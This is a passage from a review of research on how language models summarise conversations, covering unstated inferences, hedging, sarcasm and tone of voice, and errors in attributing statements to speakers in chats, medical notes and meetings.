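These are percentages of facts, so they aren't comparable with GPT-4's 23%, which is a percentage of summaries. One chat summary that Zhou and colleagues print breaks into 12 facts. If 93.1% of facts are supported, a summary of that length would contain a little under one unsupported fact on average.

The judge is also told to accept a fact that "can be inferred" from the conversation. "Their son Johnny" would probably pass, so the scores are a poor measure of how often models make reasonable guesses. Even under this lenient standard, models still appear to write things about short informal chats that the chats don't support.

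The human-written summaries in the two datasets scored 84.9%, lower than the summaries from any of the models. The researchers blame heavy compression and the conventions of each dataset. Some of the shortfall may also come from human writers who inferred more than the judge would accept.

### Whether a summary should add what nobody said

Seals and Shalin argue that a good summary often has to add content. In one of their constructed examples, a user asks a voice assistant, "Is there a heat warning today?" They say a proper summary would report that the user wanted to know about heat warnings, and would name the area. In another, the user asks, "Do I need gloves today?" They summarise this as the user asking whether it was cold enough for gloves, and add the place and date.

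The examples support the argument to different degrees. An assistant can look up the user's location and the date, so adding them involves no guesswork. "Cold enough" is a guess about why the user asked. It's a good guess, but someone planning to prune roses that afternoon could ask the same question.

Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, take the stricter view. Their list of summary errors includes explanations from outside the conversation, such as a definition or a speaker's reason for saying something. In their invented example, someone asks for a steak recipe, and the summary adds "probably because they were hungry". They count this as an error despite the "probably". If the rule were applied consistently, the human summary of the wool negotiation in DialogSum, which Chen and colleagues presented as a good example, would also contain an error. It gives the faster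 delivery as the reason for signing, although neither speaker does.

*Don't Scroll Back* (2026), a paper on summarising dialogue as it unfolds, instead instructs its judge to label "reasonable inference" as no error. The same sentence could therefore lower a summary's score in one study but not in another.

This choice can matter a lot in medical notes. For *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had a language model write notes from 100 conversations between doctors and patients, then had an LLM judge score the same notes under two sets of instructions. When the judge had to reject anything the transcript didn't state directly, it marked 35.2% of the content as hallucinated. When it could accept inferences that a trained clinician would reasonably draw, the figure fell to 9.1%. Human annotators put it at 10.4%. The researchers work for Augnito, a company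 that sells clinical documentation software.

Inference accounts for only part of the 26-point fall, because the lenient judge also had a medical knowledge base and instructions to accept paraphrases and alternative drug names. The strict judge had rejected "lisinopril" because the patient used the brand name, Zestril. The lenient judge and the humans may also have objected to different statements, even though their averages agree. A company that sells such software has an interest in the lower number.

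Ferracane and colleagues take a position between these. They count circumstantial inferences as inconsistencies, but say these may be reasonable in open-ended conversation and that their importance depends on the setting. They point out that inferring a patient's diabetes from talk about blood sugar has more serious consequences than inferring a family relationship.

Abridge, which makes medical note-taking software, turns this idea into a grading scheme in *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* (2025), a white paper co-written by Lipton. The scheme separately grades how well the transcript supports a statement and how much harm the statement could do. An inference is "reasonable" if other readings are highly unlikely and most clinicians would confidently draw the same conclusion from the transcript alone. It is "questionable" if other readings are also plausible. In the company's example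 of an inference, a note mentions diabetes although nobody used the word. The conversation was about continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar.

### What cancelability can settle

Cancelability is one way to test these positions. Betsy could have added, "I know he isn't ours, but someone has to fetch him," without contradicting anything in the chat, so "their son" is an inference. The diabetes example gives the same result. Doctors also prescribe metformin to people whose blood sugar is raised but not yet in the diabetic range, and this doctor could have added, "We want to stop this turning into diabetes."

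But "Ben isn't coming on Friday" is cancelable too. A summariser that left out everything cancelable would lose the main point of Ben's answer, and its literal summary would be no use to someone counting chairs. The strict view therefore can't be right for every inference. The test separates what people said from what a listener inferred, but it doesn't determine which inferences belong in the summary.

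It helps to ask whether the speaker meant the listener to draw the conclusion. Ben wanted Ana to understand that he wasn't coming, so a summary that omits his implied "no" misses what he meant. Greg wasn't trying to tell Betsy who Johnny's parents are, so a summary that just says "Johnny" still reports correctly what they told each other. The only reason to add "their son" is to help the reader.

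The difference also affects what a summariser can learn from the rest of the transcript. Ben has a reason to correct Ana if she misreads him, so each further turn without a correction makes the reading a little more likely to be right. If Johnny isn't Greg and Betsy's son, they have no reason to say so, because both already know, so their silence is hardly evidence that he is. Seals and Shalin describe such conclusions as default reasoning, in which people rely on what is generally true until new information overturns it. When a conclusion depends on common ground, that information may never appear in the transcript.

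### A rule for when to state an inference

None of these papers gives a formula for weighing likelihood against stakes. The following rule is constructed for illustration. Let *p* be the probability that an inference is correct. Stating it brings some benefit to the reader if it is correct and some cost if it is wrong, both measured against leaving it out. The expected gain is *p* × benefit − (1 − *p*) × cost, which is positive only when

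*p* > cost / (cost + benefit).

Suppose that Johnny is the couple's son with probability 0.9, and that the benefit of saying so if it is true and the harm of saying so if it is false are both 1. The threshold is 1/2, so the summary should say it. Suppose that the patient on metformin has diabetes, also with probability 0.9. The benefit of recording it is again 1, but a false diagnosis in a medical record could affect treatment for years, so we set the harm at 19. The threshold rises to 19/20, or 0.95, and the summary should not state the diagnosis as fact, even though it is as likely to be true as the statement about Johnny.

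The numbers are invented. The harm from a wrong inference depends on how people will use the summary. If a kindergarten kept it as a record of who may collect Johnny, "their son" might need as much certainty as the diagnosis. The rule also explains what is wrong with "probably because they were hungry". Even if it is true, readers learn almost nothing from it, and as the benefit approaches zero, the threshold approaches 1.

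*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a similar trade-off in a block-building game. Some instructions leave out the colour or number of blocks, and the natural inference is to match the previous structure. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5. A model that guesses correctly with probability *p* can expect 20*p* − 10 points, while one that asks and then builds correctly gets 5, so guessing scores higher on average only when *p* is above 0.75. The natural inference was always right for one speaker, but for the other it was right in only 4 of the 12 incomplete instructions.

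GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all gave lower confidence ratings with the unreliable speaker, but they used questions inefficiently when they were allowed to ask them. In some cases they asked too often, whoever the speaker was, and in others they guessed when a question would have been worth asking. The game is very different from summarising a chat, but the results suggest that a model can show less confidence in an inference and still act on it.

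### Hedging

A summariser can also include an inference and mark it as uncertain. Suppose that a hedge such as "probably" keeps 0.6 of the benefit, and that it reduces the cost of a mistake from 1 to 0.2 for Johnny and from 19 to 2 for the diagnosis. These are the expected gains with *p* still at 0.9:

| Inference | Stated as fact | Hedged | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny is their son | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0 |
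| The patient has diabetes | −1.00 | 0.34 | 0 |

By these figures, a summary should hedge the diagnosis but can state that Johnny is their son, which seems about right. Most readers of a chat summary would find "Johnny, who is presumably their son" too cautious, and hedging every small inference would make a summary tiring to read.

A model can choose sensibly only if it can tell a fair guess from a near certainty. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt that models can do this. They took 105 items from COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning, and split each into two pairs of statements, such as a drought in a region and the crops perishing as a result. For each of the 210 pairs, 25 to 30 people rated how likely the outcome was on a scale from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, then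 rated each pair 30 times. The models largely agreed with people about outcomes that were very likely or very unlikely, but they rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale, though this tendency was weaker in GPT-5.

If models treat inferences in a conversation the same way, they will state some fair guesses as facts and omit others that they should have included with a "possibly". This evidence is indirect, because the models rated single sentences rather than writing summaries. People also disagreed most about the middling cases, so there may be no agreed value of *p* for the rule.

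Judges can also overlook a missing hedge. Vachhani and colleagues give "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) as an example of an acceptable inference for a patient with burning stomach pain who takes antacids. In the full consultation they print, the doctor says only that tests are needed, including one for a bacterium that can cause ulcers. The note lists "Peptic ulcer disease" without the "likely", and the lenient judge accepts it. It was reasonable to suspect an ulcer, but the doctor hadn't diagnosed one. The same note records "a 15 pack-year history" of smoking. Pack-years are packs a day multiplied by years, but the patient had mentioned only the fifteen years.

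A summary can sometimes give the evidence and leave the conclusion to the reader. "The patient will continue metformin, and the doctor will monitor HbA1c" contains no guess, and another doctor will see at once that it suggests diabetes. A relative may not, and would learn more from "probably for diabetes". With Abridge, the clinician who saw the patient reviews each note before it enters the medical record and can remove a wrong guess. Most chat and meeting summaries go to readers who weren't there without any such review.

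## Sarcasm, jokes and tone of voice

Giving the evidence and leaving the conclusion to the reader works badly with sarcasm. If a summary repeats Ben's remark that he can't wait to spend another evening in arrivals, readers who don't know him as Ana does may take it literally, because nothing in the wording marks it as sarcastic. Leaving the remark out avoids this misreading, but readers then learn that he is going to the airport without learning that he resents it.

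Ferracane and colleagues give an example from their annotation study that they class as a figurative error. Alyssa asks Derek whether he has seen "Fergies national anthem". He replies, "This is not normal. I saw it last week", and Alyssa adds, "The best part is that she acts like she nailed it." In the model's summary, Alyssa likes Fergie's national anthem.

Alyssa gives no opinion in her opening question. Derek's reply suggests that something was wrong with the performance, and Alyssa doesn't object. Her next message makes clear that she thinks Fergie sang badly, because people mostly say that someone "acts like" they succeeded when they didn't. The singer's confidence amuses her. The model probably got "likes" from "the best part", and Alyssa does enjoy the performance, but as a joke. A fair summary would be that she and Derek make fun of it. "Alyssa and Derek discuss Fergie's national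 anthem" would avoid the false report only by leaving out their attitude.

The survey *Automatic Sarcasm Detection* (2016) describes the linguist Rachel Giora's theory that irony is negation without a word such as "not". This fits Ben's message, since he means that he can wait. It fits Alyssa's less well, because she does think that Fergie acted as if she had nailed it. A program that checked each message for a reversed meaning might find nothing to correct in hers.

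The survey also lists ways people respond to sarcasm, including laughter, a smile, silence, a change of topic and sarcasm in return. These reactions can help a summariser, and *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context* (2018) notes that even people often struggle to recognise sarcasm in an isolated remark. But a transcript doesn't show smiles and may not show silences.

### What a transcript leaves out

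Alyssa and Derek were typing, so the model saw the same words as they did. For spoken conversations, developers often use a cascade, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a text model summarises it. *Summarizing Speech* (Retkowski, Züfle et al., 2025) points out that prosody (intonation, rhythm and emphasis) carries meaning but is often lost in this process.

In the sentence "I never said he stole my bag", stressing "he" can suggest that somebody else took it, while stressing "my" can suggest that he stole someone else's bag. The summary "She denied saying that he stole her bag" is accurate in both cases but omits what she implied.

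Sarcasm can depend on delivery in the same way. *Spoken in Jest, Detected in Earnest* (2025), a review of research on recognising sarcasm, gives as examples a blank face, exaggerated nodding and enthusiastic words said in a bored voice. According to studies reviewed in *When Models Hear What They Expect* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), slower speech is one of the most consistent signs of sarcasm across languages. Pitch is much less reliable, since some studies of English find that sarcastic speakers lower it and others find that they raise it. Listeners can still recognise sarcasm from prosody alone, sometimes before they hear the sarcastic word.

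SAMSum and DialogSum can't show how much this loss matters, because writers composed most of their conversations as text.

### Stress on one word

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Can LLMs Understand the Implication of Emphasized Sentences in Dialogue?*, tested whether models understand stress when the text marks it. For their benchmark, Emphasized-Talk, annotators read part of an everyday dialogue, chose two different words or phrases to stress in the current sentence, and wrote down what each choice would imply. Lin and Lee discarded items where annotators stressed the same word but gave it clearly different meanings, which left 984 samples.

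The models received the dialogue with the stressed word in quotation marks and had to state the implied meaning in one sentence. Three people rated each answer from 0 to 5. Claude 3 Sonnet had the highest average of the seven models, 3.73, followed by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) with 3.59 and Llama 3 70B with 3.51. Llama 2 7B had the lowest, 2.61.

In one dialogue, a customer looking for a shopping cart complains that "there isn't a single one right now". When the customer stresses "single", they mean that there is not even one, but Claude 3 Sonnet answered that they needed a cart for individual use. The model correctly answered that no carts were available at the moment when the stress was on "right now".

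These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and they are hard to interpret without a rating for human answers. The annotators also imagined the stress instead of hearing it. *StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) used recordings of a professional actor reading each sentence with at least two stress patterns. The models chose between two interpretations, so guessing would give about 50%.

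| Who or what answered | Input | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People (on a sample of 100 recordings) | Recording | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o | Written sentence with the stressed words marked | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o, after another program had transcribed the speech and marked the stress | Recording | 83.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Recording | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o audio | Recording | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Recording | 64.6% |
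| Five other audio models | Recording | 49.5% to 56.8% |

GPT-4o could usually work out what the stress meant when given its location. The audio version did much worse, so detecting the stress seems to have been harder than interpreting it. Yosha and colleagues raised the score of one of the five weaker models from 53.2% to 86.2% by fine-tuning it on about 17,000 synthetic recordings.

Newer audio models may do better without special training. The result for the marked sentences still suggests that a cascade could keep much of this information by marking stressed words in the transcript. For summaries this is a guess, because StressTest uses multiple-choice questions about sentences that people chose because stress changes their meaning.

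### Recognising sarcasm in recordings

Giving a model the recording as well as the transcript can create a new problem. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested whether two open models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, could identify sarcasm in 1,202 clips from English-language sitcoms and 2,705 from Chinese stand-up comedy. About half of the clips were sarcastic.

When Qwen3-Omni received the sound as well as the words, it missed less sarcasm but more often mistook other speech for sarcasm. In English, the share of all clips in which it missed sarcasm fell by 7.5 percentage points, while the share with false alarms rose by 9.8 points. In Chinese, misses fell by 9.7 points and false alarms rose by 8.6 points.

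Adding the sound would do more harm than good in ordinary conversation, where sarcasm is presumably much rarer. Because half the clips were sarcastic, the English figures mean that the model caught about another 15% of the sarcastic clips and misread about another 20% of the sincere ones. Suppose 5 of the 100 remarks in a meeting are sarcastic and the same rates apply. Adding the sound would catch, on average, less than one extra sarcastic remark and cause the model to misread about 19 more sincere ones as sarcastic. A summary might then report that someone mocked a proposal they had praised.

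The false alarms tended to occur because the models treated raised pitch and irregular pauses as signs of sarcasm, although the sarcastic speakers in the English clips had lower pitch on average. When the researchers changed only the pitch and pauses in sincere clips that the models had classified correctly, the models labelled up to 60% of them sarcastic. Gemini 3 Flash Preview made the same kind of mistake. Excitement can also raise a speaker's pitch, so someone who is delighted with a present might be particularly likely to be misread as sarcastic.

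Words alone often reveal a good deal about whether a speaker is being sarcastic, at least in the datasets researchers use. In *MuSaG* (2025), a German sarcasm test, the best text model had an F1 score of 83.3, while the best result from sound alone was 67.0 (F1 combines false alarms and missed cases in one number). *CLASH* (2026) also finds that Qwen3-Omni distinguishes sarcastic from sincere speech better when researchers preserve the words than when they preserve the prosody.

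Models may fail to use tone even when they have the information. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) traces cues such as tone of voice through several audio models. In all of the models, the first stage, which converts sound into a form the model can process, represents these cues strongly, but the models differ in how they use the cues afterwards.

A model that works directly from sound can also lose some of the content. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) compares transcript and speech versions of 354 conversations in ten languages, and finds that the loss varies greatly between models. The two models that lost most recovered more when given transcripts of the user's earlier turns than when given a transcript of the latest turn. A summariser with the same weakness might miss a fact mentioned ten minutes earlier, even if it picks up the tone of a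 remark.

### Sarcasm that people miss

Even a perfect recording wouldn't always show whether a remark was sarcastic. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) distinguishes the sarcasm an author intends from the sarcasm an audience perceives. Most earlier datasets relied on labels from other readers or on indirect signs such as hashtags. Oprea and Magdy asked people to label their own tweets, and the leading sarcasm detectors of the time did worse on these than on the earlier datasets.

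Jang and Frassinelli (2025) also study the gap between intended and perceived sarcasm, including sarcasm that human observers miss. A summariser is also an observer, usually with less common ground than the people in the conversation. *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (2020), a survey of sentiment analysis, links low agreement between human annotators of sarcasm to sarcasm's dependence on common ground. It seems unreasonable to count a model's literal reading as a pragmatic failure if attentive people with the same evidence would also have taken the remark literally.

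In a constructed continuation, Ana answers Ben's remark about arrivals with "Great, you can collect my parents on Sunday too." She may have taken him seriously, or she may be joking back. If she was serious, the summary has to report a real request as well as Ben's sarcasm. A cautious summary based only on the transcript could say that Ben remarked, apparently sarcastically, that he couldn't wait, and that Ana suggested he collect her parents too.

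### Emotion and tone in actual summaries

Few studies have directly measured sarcasm or humour in summaries. In Ferracane and colleagues' annotation study, figurative errors and three other categories together made up about 45% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca, but that share is weak evidence of how often models misread a joke when there is one. The closest recent work is about emotion.

*Dialogue Summarization with Emotion Dynamics Using Topic- and Participant-Centric Decomposition* (Xiang, Neerincx and Tan, 2026) used small Llama models to summarise 26 business meetings and 150 emotionally expressive two-person conversations. In some versions, the transcript labelled every utterance with an emotion, such as happiness, frustration or anger, and the prompt asked the model to preserve how each person's emotions changed. Another model then listed the emotions in each summary in order. The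 score was the share of short emotion sequences in the original labels that also appeared in this list.

With both the labels and the instruction, the larger Llama model's emotion score rose from 0.38 to 0.54 for the meetings and from 0.38 to 0.47 for the two-person conversations, but its content score fell slightly. With the instruction but no labels, the emotion score rose to 0.44 for the meetings but fell to 0.35 for the two-person conversations.

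Xiang and colleagues scored the summaries against the same emotion labels that appeared in the transcript. The improvement therefore shows that the models could pass on emotions they had been given, which is easier than recognising them. The labels also didn't include "sarcastic". If someone had labelled Ben's remark "excited", a summary that repeated the mistake would have scored well.

In *Spoken DialogSum*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared audio models with cascades. They rewrote DialogSum's dialogues to sound more like natural speech, voiced them with a speech synthesiser, and paired each with a factual summary and one about the speakers' emotions. On the emotional summaries, the audio model SALMONN-13B scored 30.8 for word overlap with the reference, compared with 21.6 for a cascade that used Llama 2. Another audio model, WavLLM, scored 27.8, but the other four scored lower than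 the cascade. None of the six audio models beat the cascade on factual summaries.

This doesn't show that the better audio models picked up information missing from the text. GPT-4o-mini had chosen the emotions by reading the dialogues, and the synthesiser then generated speech to match. The text model's input therefore already contained the evidence for the labels, but the model was old and may simply have phrased its summaries differently from the references. A fair test would need recordings in which the voice changes the meaning of the words.

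*Beyond Transcripts* (Chaparala, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) used real speech from 13 telephone conversations. People who summarised from the audio wrote about half as much as those who used the transcript, and included 19% of the key facts, compared with 38%. The difference largely disappeared after a second person edited each summary using the same kind of source as its writer.

In another part of the experiment, people who had summarised a call from its transcript then listened to the call and could revise their summaries. They added and deleted only about 1% of the words. Perhaps the voices in these calls rarely affected what belonged in a summary, or perhaps the writers felt they had already finished. The researchers had no measure of whether the summaries, human or automatic, represented the speakers' prosody correctly.

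## Who said it, and from whose point of view

A summariser that gets Ben's tone right still has to put his words into the third person, which takes more than swapping pronouns. In another constructed exchange, Ben writes to Ana, "I already paid you for the tickets", and she answers, "You haven't, I checked this morning." Converting Ben's message takes three steps, and each can go wrong:

1. Resolve each pronoun. "I" is Ben and "you" is Ana, so the message is about Ben paying Ana. A summariser that mixes them up writes that Ana paid Ben.
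2. Attach the claim to its speaker. "Ana says that Ben has paid her" has the money going the right way, but credits the claim to the person who denies it.
3. Keep the claim marked as something said. "Ben says he has already paid Ana" does this. "Ben has already paid Ana" is viewpoint distortion, and it settles an argument that the two of them haven't settled.

### Working out who "you" and "we" are

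In *He Said, She Said*, Bertsch, Neubig and Gormley (2022) treated this conversion as a separate task from summarising. Their annotators rewrote 833 SAMSum chats line by line in the third person. The task combines four operations: working out what each pronoun refers to, changing the grammar, making the language formal, and attributing emotions to the right person. For example, Laura's message "I need a new printer :/" becomes "Laura is frustrated that she needs a new printer."

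In a chat between two people, "I" and "you" are usually easy to resolve. "We" is harder, because it may include someone outside the chat, as in "I need to talk to my husband. We might have other plans." When the annotators couldn't tell who "we" referred to, they wrote "Laura and others".

Bertsch and colleagues then trained BART to do the rewriting. One version took only a single message at a time as input, and it turned Hannah's question to Amanda, "Hey, do you have Betty's number?", into a question to John. The annotators had read the whole chat, so the training examples contained names that couldn't be inferred from a single message, and the model apparently learned to make names up. Adding the earlier messages wouldn't have helped, since Hannah's question opens the chat. A version that also took the later messages as input did better, and human judges preferred its output in 86% of 22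 conversations.

A model can have the whole conversation and still refer to the wrong person in its summary. In a constructed example from Seals and Shalin, an interviewer asks a patient, "What do you do when you're annoyed?" The patient later mentions letting people know "they're annoying me". The summary of the interviewer's question, starred as incorrect, is "What do you do when they are annoying?"

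The "they" presumably comes from the patient's answer. Seals and Shalin object that the reader can't identify who it refers to, and that it moves the focus away from what the patient does. "They" could mean the patient or the people who annoy the patient. The summary also keeps the first "you", so the conversion is unfinished as well as wrong. Seals and Shalin would have kept the original question, which in the third person could be "The interviewer asks what the patient does when annoyed."

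Words like "this" cause similar trouble. When Khairy and colleagues tested meeting assistants, the largest group of failures (27.3%) came from turning a vague remark into a definite claim. Their examples of vague wording are "this" and "too great", where the transcript doesn't make clear what the speaker meant. The assistants were answering questions about meetings rather than summarising them, but a summariser has to interpret the same remarks.

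### The ten errors in DIAL-SUMMER

Ramnath and colleagues argue that most error lists for dialogue summaries are adapted from work on news, and so leave out the mistakes that arise when a narrator reports what the speakers said. Their own list has five dialogue-level errors, which concern speakers and turns, and five errors within a turn, which concern what somebody said.

Invented mistakes about one conversation illustrate the list. A person asks an AI assistant to search for a steak and mushroom recipe. The assistant says it is looking online and describes a dish with roasted beets and potato salad. The person says it sounds "very yummy", and the assistant asks whether they are in the mood for a homemade recipe.

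| Level | Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Wrong turn sequence | Turns appear in the wrong order | The assistant asks about a homemade recipe before the person says "yummy" |
| Dialogue | Missed turn | A whole turn is absent | The assistant's last question is missing |
| Dialogue | Speaker misattribution | The wrong speaker gets the credit | The assistant finds the recipe yummy |
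| Dialogue | Speaker identity bias | The summary assumes a speaker's gender, race or the like | The person becomes "she" |
| Dialogue | Viewpoint distortion | Something a speaker said becomes a fact | "The assistant began looking up a recipe" |
| Within a turn | Wrong linking | Details from the conversation are wrongly combined | Roasted potato and beet salad |
| Within a turn | Changed meaning | A word or phrase alters what the speaker meant | Steak and tofu |
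| Within a turn | Extrinsic conversation | A speaker "says" something they never said | The person also asks for a side of greens |
| Within a turn | Extrinsic context | The summary adds an outside explanation | The person was probably hungry |
| Within a turn | Missed conversation | Any detail is absent | No potato salad |

Ramnath and colleagues then looked for these errors in summaries that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote of 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant. The conversations came from a public dataset and had 4 to 20 turns each. The prompt asked for a detailed, clear and faithful paragraph. Two experienced annotators checked each summary for each type of error, and the researchers resolved disagreements.

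At least one hallucination error appeared in 70.3% of the summaries. "Hallucination" is a broad category that covers every type in the table except viewpoint distortion and the two kinds of omission, so it includes misordered turns as well as invented requests. Ferracane and colleagues found an inconsistency in 23% of GPT-4 summaries, but their model, conversations and definitions were different, so the higher figure doesn't show that summaries have got worse.

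The omission figures depend even more on the definition. A missed turn, found in 29.7% of summaries, is any turn other than a greeting that the summary doesn't acknowledge at all. Most of these turns came from the middle of the conversation. Missed conversation was found in 73.4%, but it covers every absent detail, and Ramnath and colleagues themselves call it unrealistic to expect a summary to include everything.

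A summary that gets the order of turns wrong can change who seems to be at fault. In one conversation, a person asks for fun shows to watch in the morning, and the assistant's suggestions include *Last Man Standing*. The person then explains that they meant talk shows and the like. The summary puts this requirement in the opening request, so the assistant appears to have ignored it. Ramnath and colleagues found many cases like this. In a customer-service summary, the same mistake could make an agent look careless for not following an instruction the customer hadn't yet given.

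### When the speaker is wrong or lying

Viewpoint distortion appeared in about 40 of the 192 summaries (20.8%) and tended to come near the beginning. People often opened by explaining why they wanted something, and the summary repeated the explanation as fact. In another example, a person turns down two series because they have too many episodes and "I don't have that much time". The summary reads, "The human did not have enough time to watch these shows." This does little harm, since people generally know how busy they are and little depends on whether the claim is true.

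Attribution matters more when the speaker may be mistaken or has a reason to lie. Suppose a customer disputing a withdrawal tells the bank, "I never gave anyone my PIN." If the summary reads "The customer never gave anyone their PIN", the next employee may think the bank has checked this. Or suppose the agent wrongly promises that refunds take three days. "Refunds take three days" repeats the mistake as if it were the bank's policy, while "The agent said that refunds take three days" is true and helps explain the customer's complaint a week later.

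AI assistants make claims of this kind about themselves. The assistant in the recipe conversation says it is looking online, but the summariser can't verify that it did. In another conversation, an assistant writes that it has just clicked the "Play" button. In the summary, the assistant "mentioned clicking" the button, which leaves open whether it did.

Naming the speaker isn't always enough, because some reporting verbs also imply that the claim is true. "Ben pointed out that he had already paid" and "Ben reminded Ana that he had paid" both imply that Ben is right and Ana is wrong. "Ben claimed" suggests that he may be lying. "Said" is duller, but it doesn't imply that the claim is true or false.

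Ramnath and colleagues call viewpoint distortion subjective because whether it counts as an error depends on how people will use the summary. They accept it when little is at stake, but not in a conversation between a bank's agent and a customer. (Most of them work at Capital One, which is a bank.)

Human writers don't always attribute a speaker's opinion to the speaker. In one of the chats that Bertsch and colleagues use, Igor complains that he has so much to do at work and is "so demotivated". The annotator writes, "Igor has too much work and too little motivation." Most readers would still understand that this is Igor's view of his workload.

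The case of Laura's printer is less clear. "Laura is frustrated that she needs a new printer" presents the need as fact, but Jamie then asks whether she is sure and suggests buying a second-hand one, and Laura concedes "could be". Putting "says" in every clause would make a summary tedious, though one "Ben said that" can cover a whole sentence. A compromise might be to drop "says" for moods and everyday plans, and to keep it when another speaker disagrees or the reader may act on the claim.

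### Meetings with many speakers

The second step, attaching claims to speakers, is unusually easy in the DIAL-SUMMER conversations because there are only two speakers, named Human and Assistant, and they take turns. "I" in one turn is normally "you" in the next, and the names show who is likely to be asking for a recipe and who is likely to be giving one. Some summaries still confused the two speakers. Misattribution and wrong turn order together affected at most 24% of the summaries.

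The names probably also explain why speaker identity bias never occurred, as "Human" doesn't indicate gender or nationality. Ramnath and colleagues kept the category because they had seen the error in summaries from other datasets, including SAMSum, where speakers have ordinary names.

In a meeting, "you" may refer to any of several people, and two speakers may hold similar views. Khairy and colleagues provide some of the best recent evidence about misattribution in meetings. They gave models human-made transcripts with speaker labels, so a wrong name in an answer was normally the model's mistake. Misattribution accounted for 16.0% of the failures they found. Converting each model's share to a count gives about 19 cases for GPT-5.2-chat, 47 for GPT-4.1 and 102 for GPT-4.1-mini, out of roughly 3,400 questions each. The newest model therefore made the mistake about a fifth as often as the smallest.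 The search favoured difficult questions, so ordinary use should produce fewer cases.

Having more speakers doesn't necessarily lead to more errors overall. These models had less trouble with parliamentary sessions of 7 to 105 speakers than with four-person design meetings. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, models summarised meetings more faithfully than everyday chats, even though the meetings averaged 8.1 speakers and the chats 2.1. Neither comparison measures misattribution separately from other errors, but it probably helps when a chair announces who is about to speak.

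### Errors that were already in the transcript

A summary can also be faithful to the transcript and still name the wrong speaker, because the transcript itself is wrong. For recorded speech, one program recognises the words and another, called a diarisation system, works out who was speaking when. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Rosa makes a remark about overfitting (a model learning its training data too closely), the system credits it to Sara, and the summary repeats the error.

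In their example from a real meeting, one participant offers to explain something, a second says only "Yeah", and a third asks whether the first has annotated their code nicely. The first replies that it currently has "a load of rubbish" in it. The speech system merged all four turns and attributed them to the second participant. A summariser that correctly resolved "I" from this transcript would wrongly report that the second participant offered to explain the code.

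He and colleagues show participants a short running summary during the meeting, so that someone can correct it when it names the wrong speaker, such as Sara instead of Rosa. In a simulation, such corrections reduced speaker errors by about 53%. A language model with the correct transcript played the participants, so real people may notice fewer mistakes. The researchers also found that even strong models such as GPT-4o made subtle mistakes when summarising a correct transcript, so a participant may be correcting the summariser rather than the speech system.

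Transcription services still make many errors of this kind. In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) tested five commercial services on 129 office meetings, each recorded through a single microphone, with about 30% of the speech overlapping. Their measure counts missing, added and wrong words, as well as correct words assigned to the wrong speaker. Error rates ranged from 33.6% for ElevenLabs to 55.1% for Deepgram. When the researchers ignored speakers, the rates for these two services were 30.4% and 31.7%, so the difference between them seems to come mostly from assigning words to the wrong speaker. The researchers work for Foyer, whose own system was in the comparison and had an error rate of 35.5%.

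Vispute and colleagues point out that a missing word only loses information, whereas a word attributed to the wrong speaker can make it seem that someone made a commitment they never made. They do not measure how often misattribution changes a summary, leaving that to future work.

In *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition*, Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) examined how transcription errors affect summaries. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash summarise short office meetings using transcripts from several competing systems, and told it to make clear who said what. Summaries based on transcripts with speaker-attributed error rates above 50% scored roughly as well as those based on the best transcripts, which had a rate of about 11%.

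The researchers take this as a sign that language models recover remarkably well from bad transcripts. That is plausible for missing words, since people in meetings repeat themselves, but much less plausible for names. As a check, Cornell and colleagues also gave every utterance in the correct transcripts a random speaker label. A summary of such a transcript is bound to credit people with things they didn't say, yet the researchers report a clear drop in scores only for the two checks in which they deleted half the words. The scores probably weren't sensitive to misattribution, so the experiment can't show that the summaries had the right names.

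### French debates without speaker labels

Some transcripts reach the summariser without speaker labels. *Can Small-Scale LLMs Balance Content Accuracy and Speaker Faithfulness* (Abrougui, Lechien and colleagues, 2026) describes work for a French company whose transcripts of political debates lack speaker labels, punctuation and capital letters. The company has to run its models locally for privacy reasons, so the researchers tested small ones, with up to 8 billion parameters. They took a public collection of French debates with human summaries, removed the labels and punctuation, and added typical speech-recognition errors, such as words replaced by others that sound alike.

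The paper's example shows how much a speaker label can matter. The moderator asks Nicolas Sarkozy for his solutions, and François Hollande cuts in to say that he will raise an allowance for schoolchildren by 25%. Without the labels, Sarkozy's name comes just before "I will raise", so the promise appears to be Sarkozy's. A model might still attribute it correctly if it happened to have information about Hollande's programme.

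Abrougui and colleagues counted a summary as correct on speakers only if it identified everyone who took part in the debate. A small DeepSeek model fine-tuned on debates from the same collection did this for 48.3% of debates. Mistral-7B, which was prompted to work step by step but not fine-tuned, did so for 17.2%. In another 17%, Mistral's summary focused on a single participant, which often made it one-sided. The test was probably small, since 48.3% and 17.2% match 14 and 5 debates out of 29. It also checked only whether the speakers appeared in the summary, so a summary that named both candidates but swapped their policies could still pass.

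The study can't fully separate the two sources of error, because the models had to work out the speakers and summarise the debate at the same time. On five real debates from the company's archive, the fine-tuned model lost most of its advantage in identifying speakers. It sometimes attributed quotes to people who appeared only in its training debates, a mistake that clearly came from the summariser.

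## Context from earlier turns and from outside the transcript

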